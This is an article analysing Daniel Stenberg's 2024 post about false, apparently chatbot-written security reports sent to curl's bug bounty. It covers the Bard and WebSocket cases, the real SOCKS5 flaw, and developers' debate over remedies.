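# Daniel Stenberg's January 2024 post "The I in LLM stands for intelligence"

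## curl's bug bounty and the false report made with Google Bard, October 2023

*The I in LLM stands for intelligence* is a blog post published on 2 January 2024 by Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who founded and leads the software project curl. It examines two false security reports, one certainly and one probably written by a chatbot, and argues that such reports take up more of a project's time when they are better written. Developers and the technology press treated the post as an early first-hand account of how large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard) were affecting the people who maintain open-source software.

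### From a private report to a published flaw

curl is an open-source command-line tool for transferring data over networks. Its library, libcurl, does the same work inside other programs, and in October 2023 Stenberg put the number of installations at over twenty billion. The code is in C, a language that leaves it to the programmer to keep data within the memory reserved for it. By Stenberg's count, in a post on daniel.haxx.se, his blog, 41% of the vulnerabilities ever found in curl would probably not have happened in a memory-safe language.

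To get outsiders to look for such mistakes, curl opened a bug bounty in April 2019 with HackerOne, whose platform receives security reports and handles the rewards. An earlier bounty had folded within months. The rules in *curl + hackerone = TRUE* (2019) let anyone claim money for a valid, previously unreported security problem in the latest release, up to 500 dollars for a low-severity flaw and up to 2,000 for a critical one. Stenberg reasoned that projects compete for researchers' time and that one that pays them will get more of it. A separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, later paid the rewards until curl stopped offering them in January 2026, as Stenberg recounted in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

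Only the sender and curl's security team, a handful of long-standing maintainers, can read a report while the team is working on it, and someone on the team usually replies within an hour, according to Stenberg (2025) in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. The team compares the claim with the source code, runs any test the sender supplied, asks questions, and decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. This triage can take hours or days and usually occupies several people. The label the team chooses when it closes the report also affects the sender's reputation score. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a sender gains seven points for a resolved vulnerability, loses five for a report that is "not applicable" and loses ten for spam.

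A confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, a public identifier such as CVE-2023-38545 that lets everyone refer to the same flaw, but a CVE doesn't prove that the flaw is real. In August 2023, Stenberg learnt from curl's mailing list that an unknown person had obtained CVE-2020-19909 for an integer overflow (a number growing too large for the space that holds it) in the option that sets how long curl waits before retrying a transfer. curl had fixed this in 2019 as an ordinary bug. The National Vulnerability Database, the American government's catalogue of CVEs, still rated its severity 9.8 out of 10, and many other sites copied the entry. Stenberg complained about this in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023).

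The curl project also places serious flaws under embargo. Because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, the project keeps both secret until the corrected version is ready and tells very few people beforehand. For CVE-2023-38545, these were the makers of Linux and BSD distributions, on a closed mailing list, and customers who had a support contract and a good reason to ask. In the 6 October 2023 issue of his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg reported that he had turned down everyone else who wrote to him.

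Auerswald (2023) passed the short public notice on to a security mailing list on 5 October, in *There is a curl "severity HIGH security problem" pre-announcement on GitHub*. The notice gave the CVE number, the severity, the version that would carry the fix (8.4.0) and the time of publication, 06:00 UTC on 11 October. It left out the range of affected versions, which would have pointed to the faulty code with very high accuracy, as Stenberg explained in the fuller text, *Severity HIGH security problem to be announced with curl 8.4.0*, from wolfSSL, which sells commercial support for curl.

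### Why a model can describe code it has not checked

An LLM can write a security advisory about a function it has never inspected. The result will have an advisory's headings, C syntax and serious tone, because the LLM's training text contains many examples of them. But it may lack specific facts, such as which function, line or change is involved. When an LLM fills such gaps with fluent inventions, this is usually called hallucination.

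*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucination statistically. It compares generating true statements with judging whether a given statement is valid, which should be easier. It proves that after initial training on text, a model will generate errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate as a judge. This minimum is low for facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, because a model can learn to judge them well, but it can't do so for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

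Later training might teach a model to admit that it does not know, but most tests give no more credit for a blank than for a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-weight model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

They did not examine Bard, but the identifier of a commit (one recorded change in a project's history) is about as arbitrary as a birthday, and a commit that fixes an undisclosed flaw should not be in any model's training text.

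Newer models still make things up. In the tests for *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models treated a non-existent JavaScript package as real when asked for help with it. The largest of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an install command, a set of options and a security tip. The model with the lowest hallucination rate in the study attributed another non-existent package to Microsoft, which gives the reader less reason to check whether it exists.

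### Report #2199174

On 10 October 2023, the day before curl was due to publish details of CVE-2023-38545, a HackerOne user filed the report that Stenberg's post calls "Exhibit A". The report, *Curl CVE-2023-38545 vulnerability code changes are disclosed on the internet* (shelldoit, 2023), came from a user who had asked Bard about the secret flaw and mistaken the answer for a leak. Bard had produced a description of the vulnerability, the code that fixed it, the name of the person responsible and the commit number. The sender claimed to have easily crafted an exploit from this material, but did not include one in the report, and demanded, "Remove this information from the internet ASAP!!!!"

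The report was odd for a bug bounty because shelldoit claimed that the embargo on a known flaw in curl had been broken, rather than reporting a new flaw. If true, this would have been serious, because attackers would have known how to exploit the flaw before users had a fix.

In Bard's version, the vulnerability was an integer overflow in curl_easy_setopt(), the function programs use to set libcurl's options, and the fix was a new check on the timeout value. The proposed code reads the timeout as a "long", one of C's whole-number types, and rejects it if it is below zero or greater than LONG_MAX. LONG_MAX is the largest value a long can hold, so the second comparison does nothing.

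curl's real code had contained a working check for years. Hölzl (2017), in *CURLOPT_TIMEOUT*, quoted it on the mailing list: libcurl multiplied the timeout by 1,000, to turn seconds into milliseconds, and therefore refused any value of INT_MAX/1000 or more, INT_MAX being the limit for the smaller type "int". Hölzl's only complaint was that the check was too strict by one. Stenberg (2017) agreed and had a correction ready within twenty minutes.

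In the January post, Stenberg concluded that Bard had mixed facts and details from old security issues into something new. CVE-2020-19909 looks like a plausible source, because some six weeks earlier a great many web pages about it had mentioned curl, an integer overflow and a time setting together. This is a guess based on the resemblance, and nobody has shown that Bard drew on it.

Other parts seem to have had no source. In *Daniel's week* for 20 October 2023, Stenberg called the numbers and commit identifiers plainly made up. The pasted text also still contained "Use code with caution. Learn more", evidently a notice from Bard's interface, and described the release of version 8.4.0 in the past tense a day before it happened.

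### The flaw that curl was keeping secret

The real CVE-2023-38545 was a heap buffer overflow and had nothing to do with timeouts. curl could write more data into a block of memory than the block could hold, overwriting the memory next to it. The bug was in curl's code for SOCKS5, a protocol for connecting through an intermediary server, or proxy. People use SOCKS5 to reach the anonymity network Tor, among other things. Programs were at risk only if they passed the destination's host name to the proxy and let it look up the network address, instead of looking up the address themselves.

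Stenberg had introduced the bug himself in February 2020, and on the day of publication he explained it at length on daniel.haxx.se. SOCKS5 allows a host name of at most 255 bytes. When curl met a longer one, it set a local variable, socks5_resolve_local, to true, which meant that it would do the lookup itself and not send the name. (Stenberg came to think this wrong in any case, since the user had asked for the opposite.)

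The function that holds this variable is a state machine. curl leaves it when it has to wait for the proxy and enters it again when more data has arrived. Each time curl entered, a line at the top reset the variable based on the user's original choice of mode, but the length check ran only in the first state. So if the proxy took a moment to answer, curl re-entered the function with the variable set to false, did not check the length again, and copied the whole name into the message for the proxy.

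curl built the message in its download buffer, which is 16 kB by default in libcurl, but its URL parser accepted host names of up to 65,535 bytes. According to the official advisory, *SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023), any buffer smaller than 65,541 bytes could overflow. The command-line tool reserves 102,400 bytes, so it was safe unless the user had limited the transfer speed to less than 65,541 bytes per second.

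An attacker could run a web server that redirected requests to a very long host name, and wait for a program that used such a proxy and followed redirects. Ordinary network delay was enough to trigger the bug. Since version 8.4.0, curl returns an error when the host name is too long.

Jay Satiro, a veteran of the project, had reported all this on 30 September in *CVE-2023-38545* (raysatiro, 2023). He goes through the function in order, links to the relevant lines, states four conditions that must hold at the same time, gives commands that make curl crash, and attaches a patch. His report and shelldoit's both have a section headed "Steps To Reproduce", but shelldoit's describes a search in Bard. Satiro's report earned 4,660 dollars, curl's largest bounty up to then.

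### What Bard got right, and why the report cost little

Stenberg wrote in October that the report contained "exactly no truth", which is a slight exaggeration. curl did fix CVE-2023-38545 in version 8.4.0. Bard wrongly credited Satiro's patch to someone whose name is masked in the public copy, but the description accurately fits Stenberg, the Swedish creator and maintainer of curl, who had worked on it for over twenty years. Correct details like these make the rest of the report more believable. A reader who finds that the version number matches curl's announcement may be inclined to trust the commit number too. But the version number had been on GitHub for days, and Stenberg's biography had been public for far longer, so Bard could get both right without access to anything secret.

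The team closed the report as not applicable and spent little time on it. In his October mail, Stenberg wrote that it was so confusing and inconsistent that nobody had to study it for long. In the January post, he credited the sender with "helpfully" naming Bard, which made it easier to see what the team was dealing with.

He leaves out a circumstance that seems to me-free readers of the record at least as important.

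 shelldoit claimed to have found a secret that the recipients already knew. Stenberg had written the faulty code and the advisory on it, so to refute the claim he had only to notice that it named the wrong function. A report of a new flaw offers maintainers no such answer to compare it with, and they have to go and search the code. Exhibit A is therefore good evidence that people were sending chatbot output to curl as fact, and rather poor evidence of what such reports cost.

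### The leak at Red Hat

The embargo on CVE-2023-38545 did break on 10 October. Late that evening, about ten hours before it was due to end, a vendor on the closed mailing list merged the real patch into a public repository, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 13 October 2023. The repository was Red Hat's, according to *The Sky Has Not Yet Fallen*, an analysis by the security firm watchTowr, and the patch included a test case that triggered the bug.

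Stenberg alerted the distributors by email at 23:00 Swedish time, mistyping the CVE number in the subject line, *the CVE-2034-38545 patched leaked* (2023). The security team considered releasing early but decided against it because rushing might introduce a mistake and users had planned for the scheduled time. The advisory, *SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow*, went out to the mailing lists at 07:58 the next morning. A day later, Red Hat engineer Migacz (2023) took the blame in *Apology for Breaking CVE-2023-38545 Embargo*. When a reader raised the matter under Stenberg's blog post, Stenberg replied that he knew and that they had apologised.

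None of this makes shelldoit's report valid. The patch in Red Hat's repository removed the assignment to socks5_resolve_local and turned a warning into an error, while Bard's text concerns a different function and does not mention proxies. Stenberg wrote in the January post that the changes "had not been disclosed on the Internet". That is true of the changes Bard described, which never existed, but it was true of the genuine patch only until it leaked late that evening.

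### First reactions

curl made the report public on 16 October, and Stenberg linked to it on the social network Mastodon, remarking that Bard had "hallucinated together something". Many of the replies were jokes. Some readers missed what was at stake, and Stenberg had to explain twice that the sender had filed the report before the flaw was public. One reply compared the case to that of a lawyer who had used ChatGPT to search for precedents and filed an argument full of invented ones.

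Brodie Robertson, who also made a video about the report, had no doubt that such things would become more common. Kurt Seifried, who had once worked at Red Hat, recalled a thought experiment from over ten years before about how an attacker could cause a security team the most work with the least effort. He wrote that LLMs had now made much of what he came up with then trivial. He didn't think a project could simply require people to pass a test before submitting reports, because an unlikely sender occasionally finds something real, and most people consider the risk of missing it unacceptable. He also expected people to burn out.

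A user named Ingvar pointed out that the sender had at least begun by mentioning Bard, and added, "Imagine if that bit had not been there?"

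## The WebSocket report and Stenberg's argument about cost, December 2023 to January 2024

About ten weeks later, curl received a false report that did not mention a chatbot. A HackerOne user called hackers_ filed report #2298307, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (2024), at 06:55 on 28 December 2023. curl made it public on 2 January 2024, the day Stenberg's post appeared. Stenberg calls it "Exhibit B" in the post.

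### Report #2298307

WebSocket is a protocol that keeps a connection open between a client and a web server so that either can send messages at any time. According to hackers_, curl's WebSocket code called strcpy, a C function that copies a string, without properly checking the string's length. An overlong string would cause a buffer overflow, which might let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

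The report began "Hello security team, Hope you are doing well :)". It linked to the exact line of source code and included steps for reproducing the problem and proposed replacement code. Stenberg found it neat and better than the average first report from a stranger. He had never encountered hackers_ before, but the account had a decent reputation on HackerOne and had reported security problems to others.

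The first step is to trigger the WebSocket code "with a crafted request", and the second is to supply a value too long for the buffer, but hackers_ included no such request or value. The third step, observing that curl uses strcpy without proper checks, amounts to reading the source. Satiro's report on the SOCKS5 flaw, by contrast, included commands that made curl crash. The only reference hackers_ gave was to a catalogue entry on overflows in the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs, although the array is a local variable on the stack.

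Stenberg sent his standard acknowledgement. Nineteen minutes later, he had read the code three times without finding an overflow, and he asked hackers_ where and how it would happen. A reader commenting on daniel.haxx.se pointed out that one of the answers opened with "Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager". Another reader noticed that hackers_ kept addressing the wrong user and could hardly write a coherent sentence when asked why. This reader guessed that the person had written the incoherent sentence and an LLM had written the rest.

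Stenberg closed the report as not applicable that afternoon, after more questions and what he called "numerous hallucinations". He wrote that the replies had several signs of having been produced by an LLM, but that he did not know for sure.

### Why nothing could overflow

To open a WebSocket connection, a client has to send the server a key made of 16 random bytes encoded in base64, which represents binary data as ordinary characters. The function that hackers_ linked to, Curl_ws_request(), prepares this key. It generates the random bytes, passes them to another curl function for encoding, and copies the result into keyval, a 40-byte array.

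Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters and pads the last group if it is incomplete. Sixteen bytes make five full groups and one incomplete group, so the key is always 6 × 4 = 24 characters long. C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, which brings the total to 25 bytes and leaves 15 bytes of keyval unused.

curl generates the key itself, and nothing that a server or user sends goes into keyval, so an attacker couldn't carry out the second step hackers_ listed.

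curl also checks the length anyway. Two lines above the call to strcpy, it compares the length of the encoded key with the size of keyval, and if the key is 40 characters or longer, the function returns an error. A programmer would have to raise the number of random bytes from 16 to 28 before the key became too long, and the check would then prevent the copy.

The function did contain a small mistake on the line directly above the one hackers_ linked to, but hackers_ did not mention it. If the check had failed, curl would have returned the error without freeing the memory that held the encoded key. The check could not fail in practice, because the key is always 24 characters long. The curl project later fixed the mistake.

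### What became of strcpy

Still, strcpy does look unsafe on its own. It has no parameter for the size of the destination, so a reader has to look elsewhere to find out whether the string fits. The check two lines up is enough only if the length from the encoding function equals the number of characters strcpy will copy. It does, but confirming that requires reading another file. An automated code checker might reasonably flag the line for human review, and a suggestion to make it sturdier would have been fair, but hackers_ reported a high-severity vulnerability.

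The proposed fix was to use strncpy, which takes a maximum length. In *no strcpy either* (2025), Stenberg complains that this function may leave the copy without its terminating zero and that it pads the rest of the destination with zeros. hackers_ had dealt with the first problem by adding the terminator separately. But the new code would have cut an overlong key short and continued, whereas curl's own code stops with an error. Stenberg thinks that copying part of a string is rarely the right choice. With the 24-character keys that curl produces, the fix would have worked but would not have made the code any safer.

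curl has since got rid of both functions. Stenberg removed the last uses of strncpy in October 2024, describing it in *Daniel's week* for 11 October 2024 as "a fairly decent marker for code that needs attention". The ban on strcpy followed in December 2025. His reason was that many people edit the same code over the decades, and a size check may gradually drift away from the copy it protects until somebody's change makes the check useless. A replacement function, curlx_strcopy(), takes the size of the destination and the length of the string as arguments and copies only if everything fits, which keeps the check and the copy together.

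This partly justifies the suspicion of strcpy, but not the report, because Stenberg was worried about what future edits might do, while hackers_ had claimed that the code could already overflow. He said the ban should also stop chatbots from complaining about strcpy in curl, where it had been "like a honey pot for generating hallucinated vulnerability claims". He called this a minor side effect and expected no net gain, since the chatbots would make up reports about something else.

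### Later reports about the same function

Stenberg keeps a public list called *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* under his username, bagder. "AI slop" is a later name for AI-written reports whose claims are false or empty. The list had 36 entries by November 2025. The reports from shelldoit and hackers_ come first, and five later entries have strcpy in their titles.

Two of those five, *Buffer overflow in strcpy* and *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in strcpy() Leading to Remote Code Execution*, rely on what appears to be the same stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress at one moment. The trace shows OpenSSL, a separate encryption library, calling strcpy while loading its configuration, but both reports attribute the problem to curl. Other people complained about many calls at once. In September 2025, for example, anony_gaku (2025) reported "multiple unsafe" uses of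 strcpy.

In October 2025, someone reported the WebSocket copy again, as #3392174. The line had moved from 581 to 1287, but the code was otherwise almost the same. This reporter disclosed that AI had helped with the analysis and claimed to have verified the details by hand. They quoted the length check and correctly calculated that the key takes up 25 bytes of a 40-byte buffer, but still concluded that the code was vulnerable, on the grounds that strcpy is inherently unsafe. Their demonstration was a small server that prints "VULNERABILITY TRIGGERED!" whenever a client sends it an ordinary WebSocket key. The first suggested fix was the one hackers_ had proposed.

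Nearly all the facts about the code in this later report are correct, but they contradict its conclusion. A maintainer could have refuted the report using its own arithmetic. Exhibit B gave no such figures, so Stenberg had to check the source code.

### "Better crap is worse"

Stenberg sets out his argument under that heading. Curl's bounty had always attracted false reports from "luck seekers", who search the source for suspicious patterns or run a basic scanner and send in whatever they find. He compares their reports to the most stupid kind of spam, because the team could spot them quickly and lost little time on them.

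A report from before ChatGPT existed illustrates what he means. In *Use of Unsafe function || Strcpy*, shobhit2401200 (2022) complained about several calls to strcpy, in sentences such as "now let suppose the value of value is more than 32". The files named were all in curl's test directory, so a maintainer could see from this alone that the report did not concern code that users run. The team closed it as not applicable.

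Better-written reports are a problem because a person has to read every report. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* promises that someone on the team will confirm "that a human has seen the report" and that the sender will get an explanation if the team rejects it. How much work follows depends on the reader's first impression. A clumsy report on an irrelevant file takes only a glance, but if a report has a plausible title, a link to the right part of the program and a proposed patch, the reader has to study the code.

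Stenberg's argument depends on good presentation having once been informative, though he doesn't explain why it was. Before LLMs, somebody who wrote a tidy advisory with a patch had usually put in some effort and knew some C, so a tidy report was a rough sign of care. Now people can use an LLM to write an equally tidy report without doing the work or checking the result. This takes them almost no effort and leaves the work to the recipient, as with spam.

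Security takes priority over nearly everything else in the project, so a developer who investigates a false report puts off fixing an annoying bug or writing a new feature. A genuine report delays the same work, but it leads to a safer program for users. Stenberg adds that dealing with rubbish drains people's energy as well as taking their time.

Stenberg won't reject every report that sounds like a chatbot, because people who aren't fluent in English use AI to translate or phrase their reports, and he finds nothing wrong with that. Such a report may well describe a real flaw. So a maintainer can no longer put much trust in good English, or dismiss a report for chatbot English alone. This seems the most important step in the argument, since it explains why a maintainer who suspects an LLM can't simply stop reading.

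The post's title is a joke, because there is no I in "LLM". It follows an older joke about insecure household gadgets, that the S in "IoT" (the Internet of Things) stands for security. The text is milder than the title. Stenberg grants that AI might find real security problems, though he had not yet seen good examples, and he thinks that even a tiny "(intelligent) human check" would greatly improve the results. He criticizes people who forward a chatbot's output unread at least as much as he criticizes the chatbot.

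He also complained that HackerOne gave projects no way to ban a reporter, and wrote that he had asked the company for one. He later added an update saying that the function existed and he had not looked in the right place. Without a ban, the only penalty was the loss of reputation points, which he considered a very small nudge when one project imposes it once. The policy that accompanies his list of AI slop is now to ban such reporters instantly. He does not expect much from this either, because a banned user can open a new account the following week.

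### What the 415 reports can show

According to the post, curl's bug bounty had received 415 reports since 2019 and paid out over 70,000 dollars. The team had confirmed 64 reports, or 15%, as security problems and classed another 77 as "informative", which usually meant an ordinary bug. The other 274, or 66%, were in neither category.

Although the post is about LLMs, the 66% covers all rejected reports, not just AI-written rubbish. ChatGPT did not exist for more than three and a half of the bounty's first five years, and the rejected reports include the 2022 complaint about strcpy. Stenberg writes that the rate of rubbish had never been a big problem. He presents two AI cases, which make up less than one per cent of the 274 rejected reports even if both are included.

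The figures are more useful as a description of triage before LLMs became common. About two reports in three were worthless, and the team coped because it could dismiss most of them quickly. If the worthless reports became harder to recognise, the workload could grow considerably even if their number didn't. The post has no figures on whether this had begun to happen.

### How far two cases carry the argument

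Neither exhibit took very much work. The team dismissed Exhibit A quickly. Exhibit B took Stenberg nineteen minutes before his first question and an unstated part of the time from then until the afternoon, some of which he must have spent waiting for replies. He was also fairly relaxed about it, because curl's WebSocket code was still experimental and the bounty did not cover it, so the sender could not have earned anything even if the flaw had been real.

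Polish alone can't explain the difference between the two exhibits, because Stenberg already knew about the flaw that Exhibit A claimed to reveal. The 2022 report is a better comparison for Exhibit B because it has the same complaint and the same high severity without the polish. But it concerns test files, and there is no record of how long the team spent on it.

The polished report was also not obviously better in substance. shobhit2401200 quoted the array sizes and some code with no length check before the copy. This may have been a real weakness, although in a program that only curl's own tests use. hackers_ pointed to code with a check directly above it.

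The best evidence for Stenberg's argument is that he read the WebSocket code three times. The function is short and the check is next to the copy, so one reading should have been enough for the person who leads the project. Presumably he reread it because the report looked competent and he wondered whether he had missed something. A maintainer who finds no bug has to decide when to stop looking, and will take longer if the sender seems to know what they are talking about.

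AI might also offset some of the lost time by helping honest reporters write more clearly, so that the team understands their reports sooner. Stenberg accepts that AI has this use but doesn't try to estimate its value. His examples make it plausible that a well-written false report takes more time to handle than a crude one, but they can't show how LLMs were affecting curl's total workload in January 2024.

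Eighteen months later, in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg roughly estimated that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for perhaps 30 minutes, and sometimes up to three hours, each. That is between 1.5 person-hours (3 × 0.5) and 12 person-hours (4 × 3) per report. Eight reports had arrived in the preceding week, which at those rates comes to between 12 and 96 person-hours. Stenberg works on curl full time and could absorb a loss of three hours, but he wrote that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project, and one bad report could use up all of that time.

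This estimate covers reports in general and is based on experience, not time records. It gives good reason to think false reports take up a lot of a small team's time, but it does not separate polished reports from crude ones. Exhibit B may have taken less total time than the low end of the estimate, since the post mentions only Stenberg working on it.

By the end of 2025, Stenberg was also objecting to the length of submissions. Posting as bagder, he announced a new sentence on curl's submission page, a request to be brief and not to use an AI to "blab hundreds of lines that will exhaust us to death".

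## How the press and developers received the post

Technology news sites and podcasts picked up the post within about a week. Most developers who responded sympathised with Stenberg but disagreed about who was to blame and what a project like curl could do.

### The coverage of January 2024

The Register, a British technology news site, ran a story on the post, and the discussion site Slashdot carried a long excerpt in *AI-Assisted Bug Reports Are Seriously Annoying For Developers*. The Register pointed out that bug hunters had begun to use AI to find and write up supposed flaws, while the people who review the reports still had to do the work themselves. In the excerpt, Stenberg "readily acknowledges" that AI can help and wants a human to check its output. The excerpt omits his defence of AI translation and his forecast that working tools would appear, and it ends with his prediction of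 more rubbish.

TechSpot's version, Maruccia's *AI-generated bug reports are becoming a big waste of time for developers*, strayed further from the original. Maruccia kept the remark that AI can do "a lot of good things", but wrote that training AI to find security problems productively was "theoretically" possible, whereas Stenberg was "sure" that people could do it. Stenberg also suspected that maintainers might learn to recognise AI-written text and dismiss reports because of it, which he thought would be unfortunate for people who use AI to translate. Maruccia left out the concern about translation and presented the dismissals as Stenberg's plan, writing that the team "will have to learn" to spot the signs and quickly dismiss the bogus submissions.

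On the podcast Changelog News, Santo (2024) read out Stenberg's full forecast that working tools would appear, and his sentence about adding a small human check. He noticed that Stenberg seemed more optimistic about the future than about the present. Santo agreed that AI still needed human involvement and expected this to last longer than some people would like to think. He did not mention translation or any of the bounty figures.

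The Register and Maruccia both gave the figure of 66%, which covers every report rejected since 2019, and neither wrote that AI had caused it. But Maruccia gave the number just after writing that AI-made reports were "becoming a real problem", and The Register began discussing AI tools two sentences after giving it. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that chatbots wrote most of the rejected reports. One Slashdot reader called 66% noise "actually pretty good", citing Sturgeon's law, the adage that ninety per cent of everything is rubbish.

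### The Hacker News thread

Stenberg's post links to a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Someone first submitted the WebSocket report there, and a moderator later replaced that link with one to the post, so the comments cover both. Some commenters analyse the exchange between hackers_ and Stenberg or argue about curl's C code, while others quote the post.

Many of them found the LLM's style obvious, with its constant apologies and excessive politeness. But they had an advantage over Stenberg, because they were reading the whole exchange and already knew what to look for. One participant pointed out that clear signs of an LLM appeared only in the replies, not in the first message. A commenter under the post, who had no doubt that ChatGPT had written the replies, admitted that the article had "primed" him to see it.

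The participants also discussed translation, which the press had ignored. One agreed with Stenberg that machine-like English does not show that a machine did the analysis. Another replied that people who need help with English should write the report in their own language and have the LLM translate it, so the reasoning remains theirs. Instead, hackers_ seemed to have asked the LLM for a bug report and then for an answer to each of Stenberg's questions.

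A developer on Slashdot wrote that he hated reporting bugs and would now have AI expand his short statements into the detail that maintainers seemed to demand. Someone replied that if the LLM could understand the short statement, so could the maintainer, and that the expansion would bury the useful facts and might add false ones. The objection seems right for a sender who can write adequate English, but it does not help one who can't.

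### Who was to blame

Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, took the post as further evidence that the AI bubble was doing society far more harm than good. The post is weak support for such a broad conclusion, because Stenberg described one kind of harm to one project and did not try to weigh it against AI's benefits, some of which he expected to come later.

Muffett (2024), who writes about encryption and privacy, responded the day after the post appeared. He complained that people who write alarming articles about AI and national security never mention that AI can make "lazy / crazy people seem credible". He then quoted the passage about the Bard report, although the WebSocket report would have fitted better because it looked more competent.

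Several commenters on daniel.haxx.se blamed the people sending the reports rather than the technology. One saw the same problem with static analysers, programs that search source code for suspicious patterns without running it. He said he would gladly read a report from someone who had used an LLM and confirmed the bug, but that people who merely wanted him to check what their "bug detector" had found should waste somebody else's time. Another commenter recalled learning as a student in 1992 that expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, could help only users who were already experts.

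One Hacker News commenter recalled people requesting CVEs twenty years earlier based only on a list of the places where a program called strcpy. In this commenter's view, LLMs had added only the apologising, the arguing and the invented code. Another replied, much as Stenberg had argued, that maintainers could dismiss the old reports with almost no effort, whereas an LLM's report looks as though somebody has worked on it. The comparison with static analysers omits this difference.

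Others thought that the senders had been given the wrong idea.

A Hacker News commenter blamed AI companies, especially OpenAI, for encouraging the belief that AI is intelligent and will soon replace people, and said it was hardly surprising if someone then trusted a chatbot to find vulnerabilities. Another compared these companies to a factory that makes excellent chocolate and advertises it as a cure for cancer. Stenberg did not mention marketing in January 2024, but he later wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that many bug reporters genuinely seemed to think they were helping, "apparently blatantly tricked by the marketing".

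The harshest comment under the post came from a reader named Aart, who likened Stenberg to a First World War commander in the Second World War who dismisses tanks just before the Germans kill him. Aart said that solutions existed, but that Stenberg would have to change so much that he could no longer contribute to curl. Another reader sarcastically asked what the solutions were, and Aart did not reply. Aart also overlooked Stenberg's prediction that working tools would come. A milder commenter predicted that an LLM would eventually handle incoming bug reports until a human had to take over, and that things would be chaotic until then.

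### Fees and deposits

The most popular remedy was to charge people a fee or donation to submit reports. One commenter under the post suggested a compulsory one-dollar donation from anyone applying for a bounty, so that they had "skin in the game". He also suggested requiring small tasks, such as improving a line of curl's documentation or explaining how the sender had found the flaw. However, an LLM can do these tasks as easily as it can write the report. Another commenter wanted a small fee that curl would refund only if it judged that AI had not written the report, which would have penalised people who used AI to translate genuine findings.

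A participant on Hacker News proposed a better version, in which a new reporter would deposit five dollars and get it back after one good-faith report, even if the report was wrong. The reporter could then submit freely. Anyone who sent junk would lose the deposit and the account, and the platform would refund deposits on accounts inactive for a month or two.

The same person pointed out that senders could still profit. If one of 100 reports earns 1,000 dollars, the lost deposits come to less than 500 dollars. At those prices, one success in 200 would roughly break even. Requiring a different payment method for each account would make repeated attempts harder. Other participants warned that card processors charge businesses more if they issue many refunds, and that well-meaning people may not want to give their card details to a stranger.

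A commenter called Frank raised a more basic objection under the post. He argued that not everyone can donate, so curl would either lose useful reports or have to open a second, free channel without rewards. He also thought a fee did not suit a project that had always tried to minimize obstacles for contributors. Someone who worked with curl at a company agreed, saying that neither he nor his employer would be able to pay, so bugs they found might go unreported.

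Stenberg himself wrote in May 2025, in a passage that Willison quotes, that curl would charge senders of AI slop for the wasted time "if we could". Two months later, in *Death by a thousand slops*, he objected to a fee because "managing money is painful", and considered dropping the rewards instead. curl dropped them in January 2026 to remove what Stenberg called the incentive for "submitting made up lies", after which a fee would have meant charging people for unpaid help.

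The proposal came up again anyway in a Hacker News thread started by jnord that month, where one participant was sure that a refundable entry fee would stop the false reports "real quick". A user called latexr replied that curl had already considered this and that its maintainers would have to handle other people's money. Another, entuno, pointed out that bounties exist partly to persuade people to report a flaw to the developers instead of selling it elsewhere, and a fee works against that. Readers of Hackaday's *The cURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) noted that a nominal fee might be too low to deter anyone, while a higher one would put off genuine reporters.

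A deposit would probably be most effective at deterring people who know their reports may be invalid. Someone who sincerely believes a chatbot's finding expects to get the money back, and by 2025 Stenberg thought many senders were sincere.

### Vetted reporters and AI filters

Some participants on Hacker News suggested accepting reports only from researchers who had passed a quick check that they were real people with relevant experience. Others noted that some platforms already keep pools of known researchers and let each project decide how open to be. But first-time reporters sometimes find real flaws, and approval would not necessarily have stopped hackers_, whose account already had a decent reputation. Another participant noticed that the account had received thanks from Adobe and Toyota.

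One Slashdot reader suggested using AI to assess the reports and award the bounties. Another joked that the real scam was to flood people with AI-generated noise until they had to buy AI services to filter it. A Hacker News commenter feared that bad filters would make things worse for everyone who took part in good faith.

In the *Changelog & Friends* episode *Where DOESN'T curl run* later in 2024, the hosts raised the idea with Stenberg, who doubted he could do it effectively. HackerOne offered stricter filtering, but it had previously caught people sending legitimate reports in quick succession. He still expected curl to add some filtering and find a fairly good balance. He called the problem manageable for now, though he could easily see it growing.

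### From complaint to early warning

In December 2024, Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, described much the same problem. Larson helps to triage reports for several open-source projects. In *Slop security reports for open source*, Larson (2024) wrote that he had recently noticed more reports that looked potentially legitimate at first glance and so took time to refute. He blamed LLMs, spurious results from scanners and a lack of critical thinking. According to Slashdot's *Open Source Maintainers Are Drowning in Junk Bug Reports Written By AI* (2024), he pointed to curl's similar findings from January. His account showed that Stenberg was not the only maintainer with this complaint, although Larson, too, was reporting an impression rather than a count.

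Larson's advice was stricter than anything in Stenberg's post. According to heise's *To the point of burnout*, he wanted maintainers to treat such reports as malicious, even if the sender had only been trying to save work. He told reporters to avoid using AI for their submissions, to have a human review every report before sending it, and not to experiment on volunteers. He suggested that platforms use CAPTCHAs to keep out automated programs, limit how many reports a person can send, and publish the names of those who send AI-written ones. He feared that maintainers would otherwise burn out.

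Stenberg had been more reluctant than Larson to assume the worst, and said on Changelog & Friends that he never wanted to be dismissive. A Hacker News commenter had likewise worried that if false reports made maintainers curt, people who might have become useful contributors would give up. By May 2025, when he announced instant bans, Stenberg had moved closer to Larson's position.

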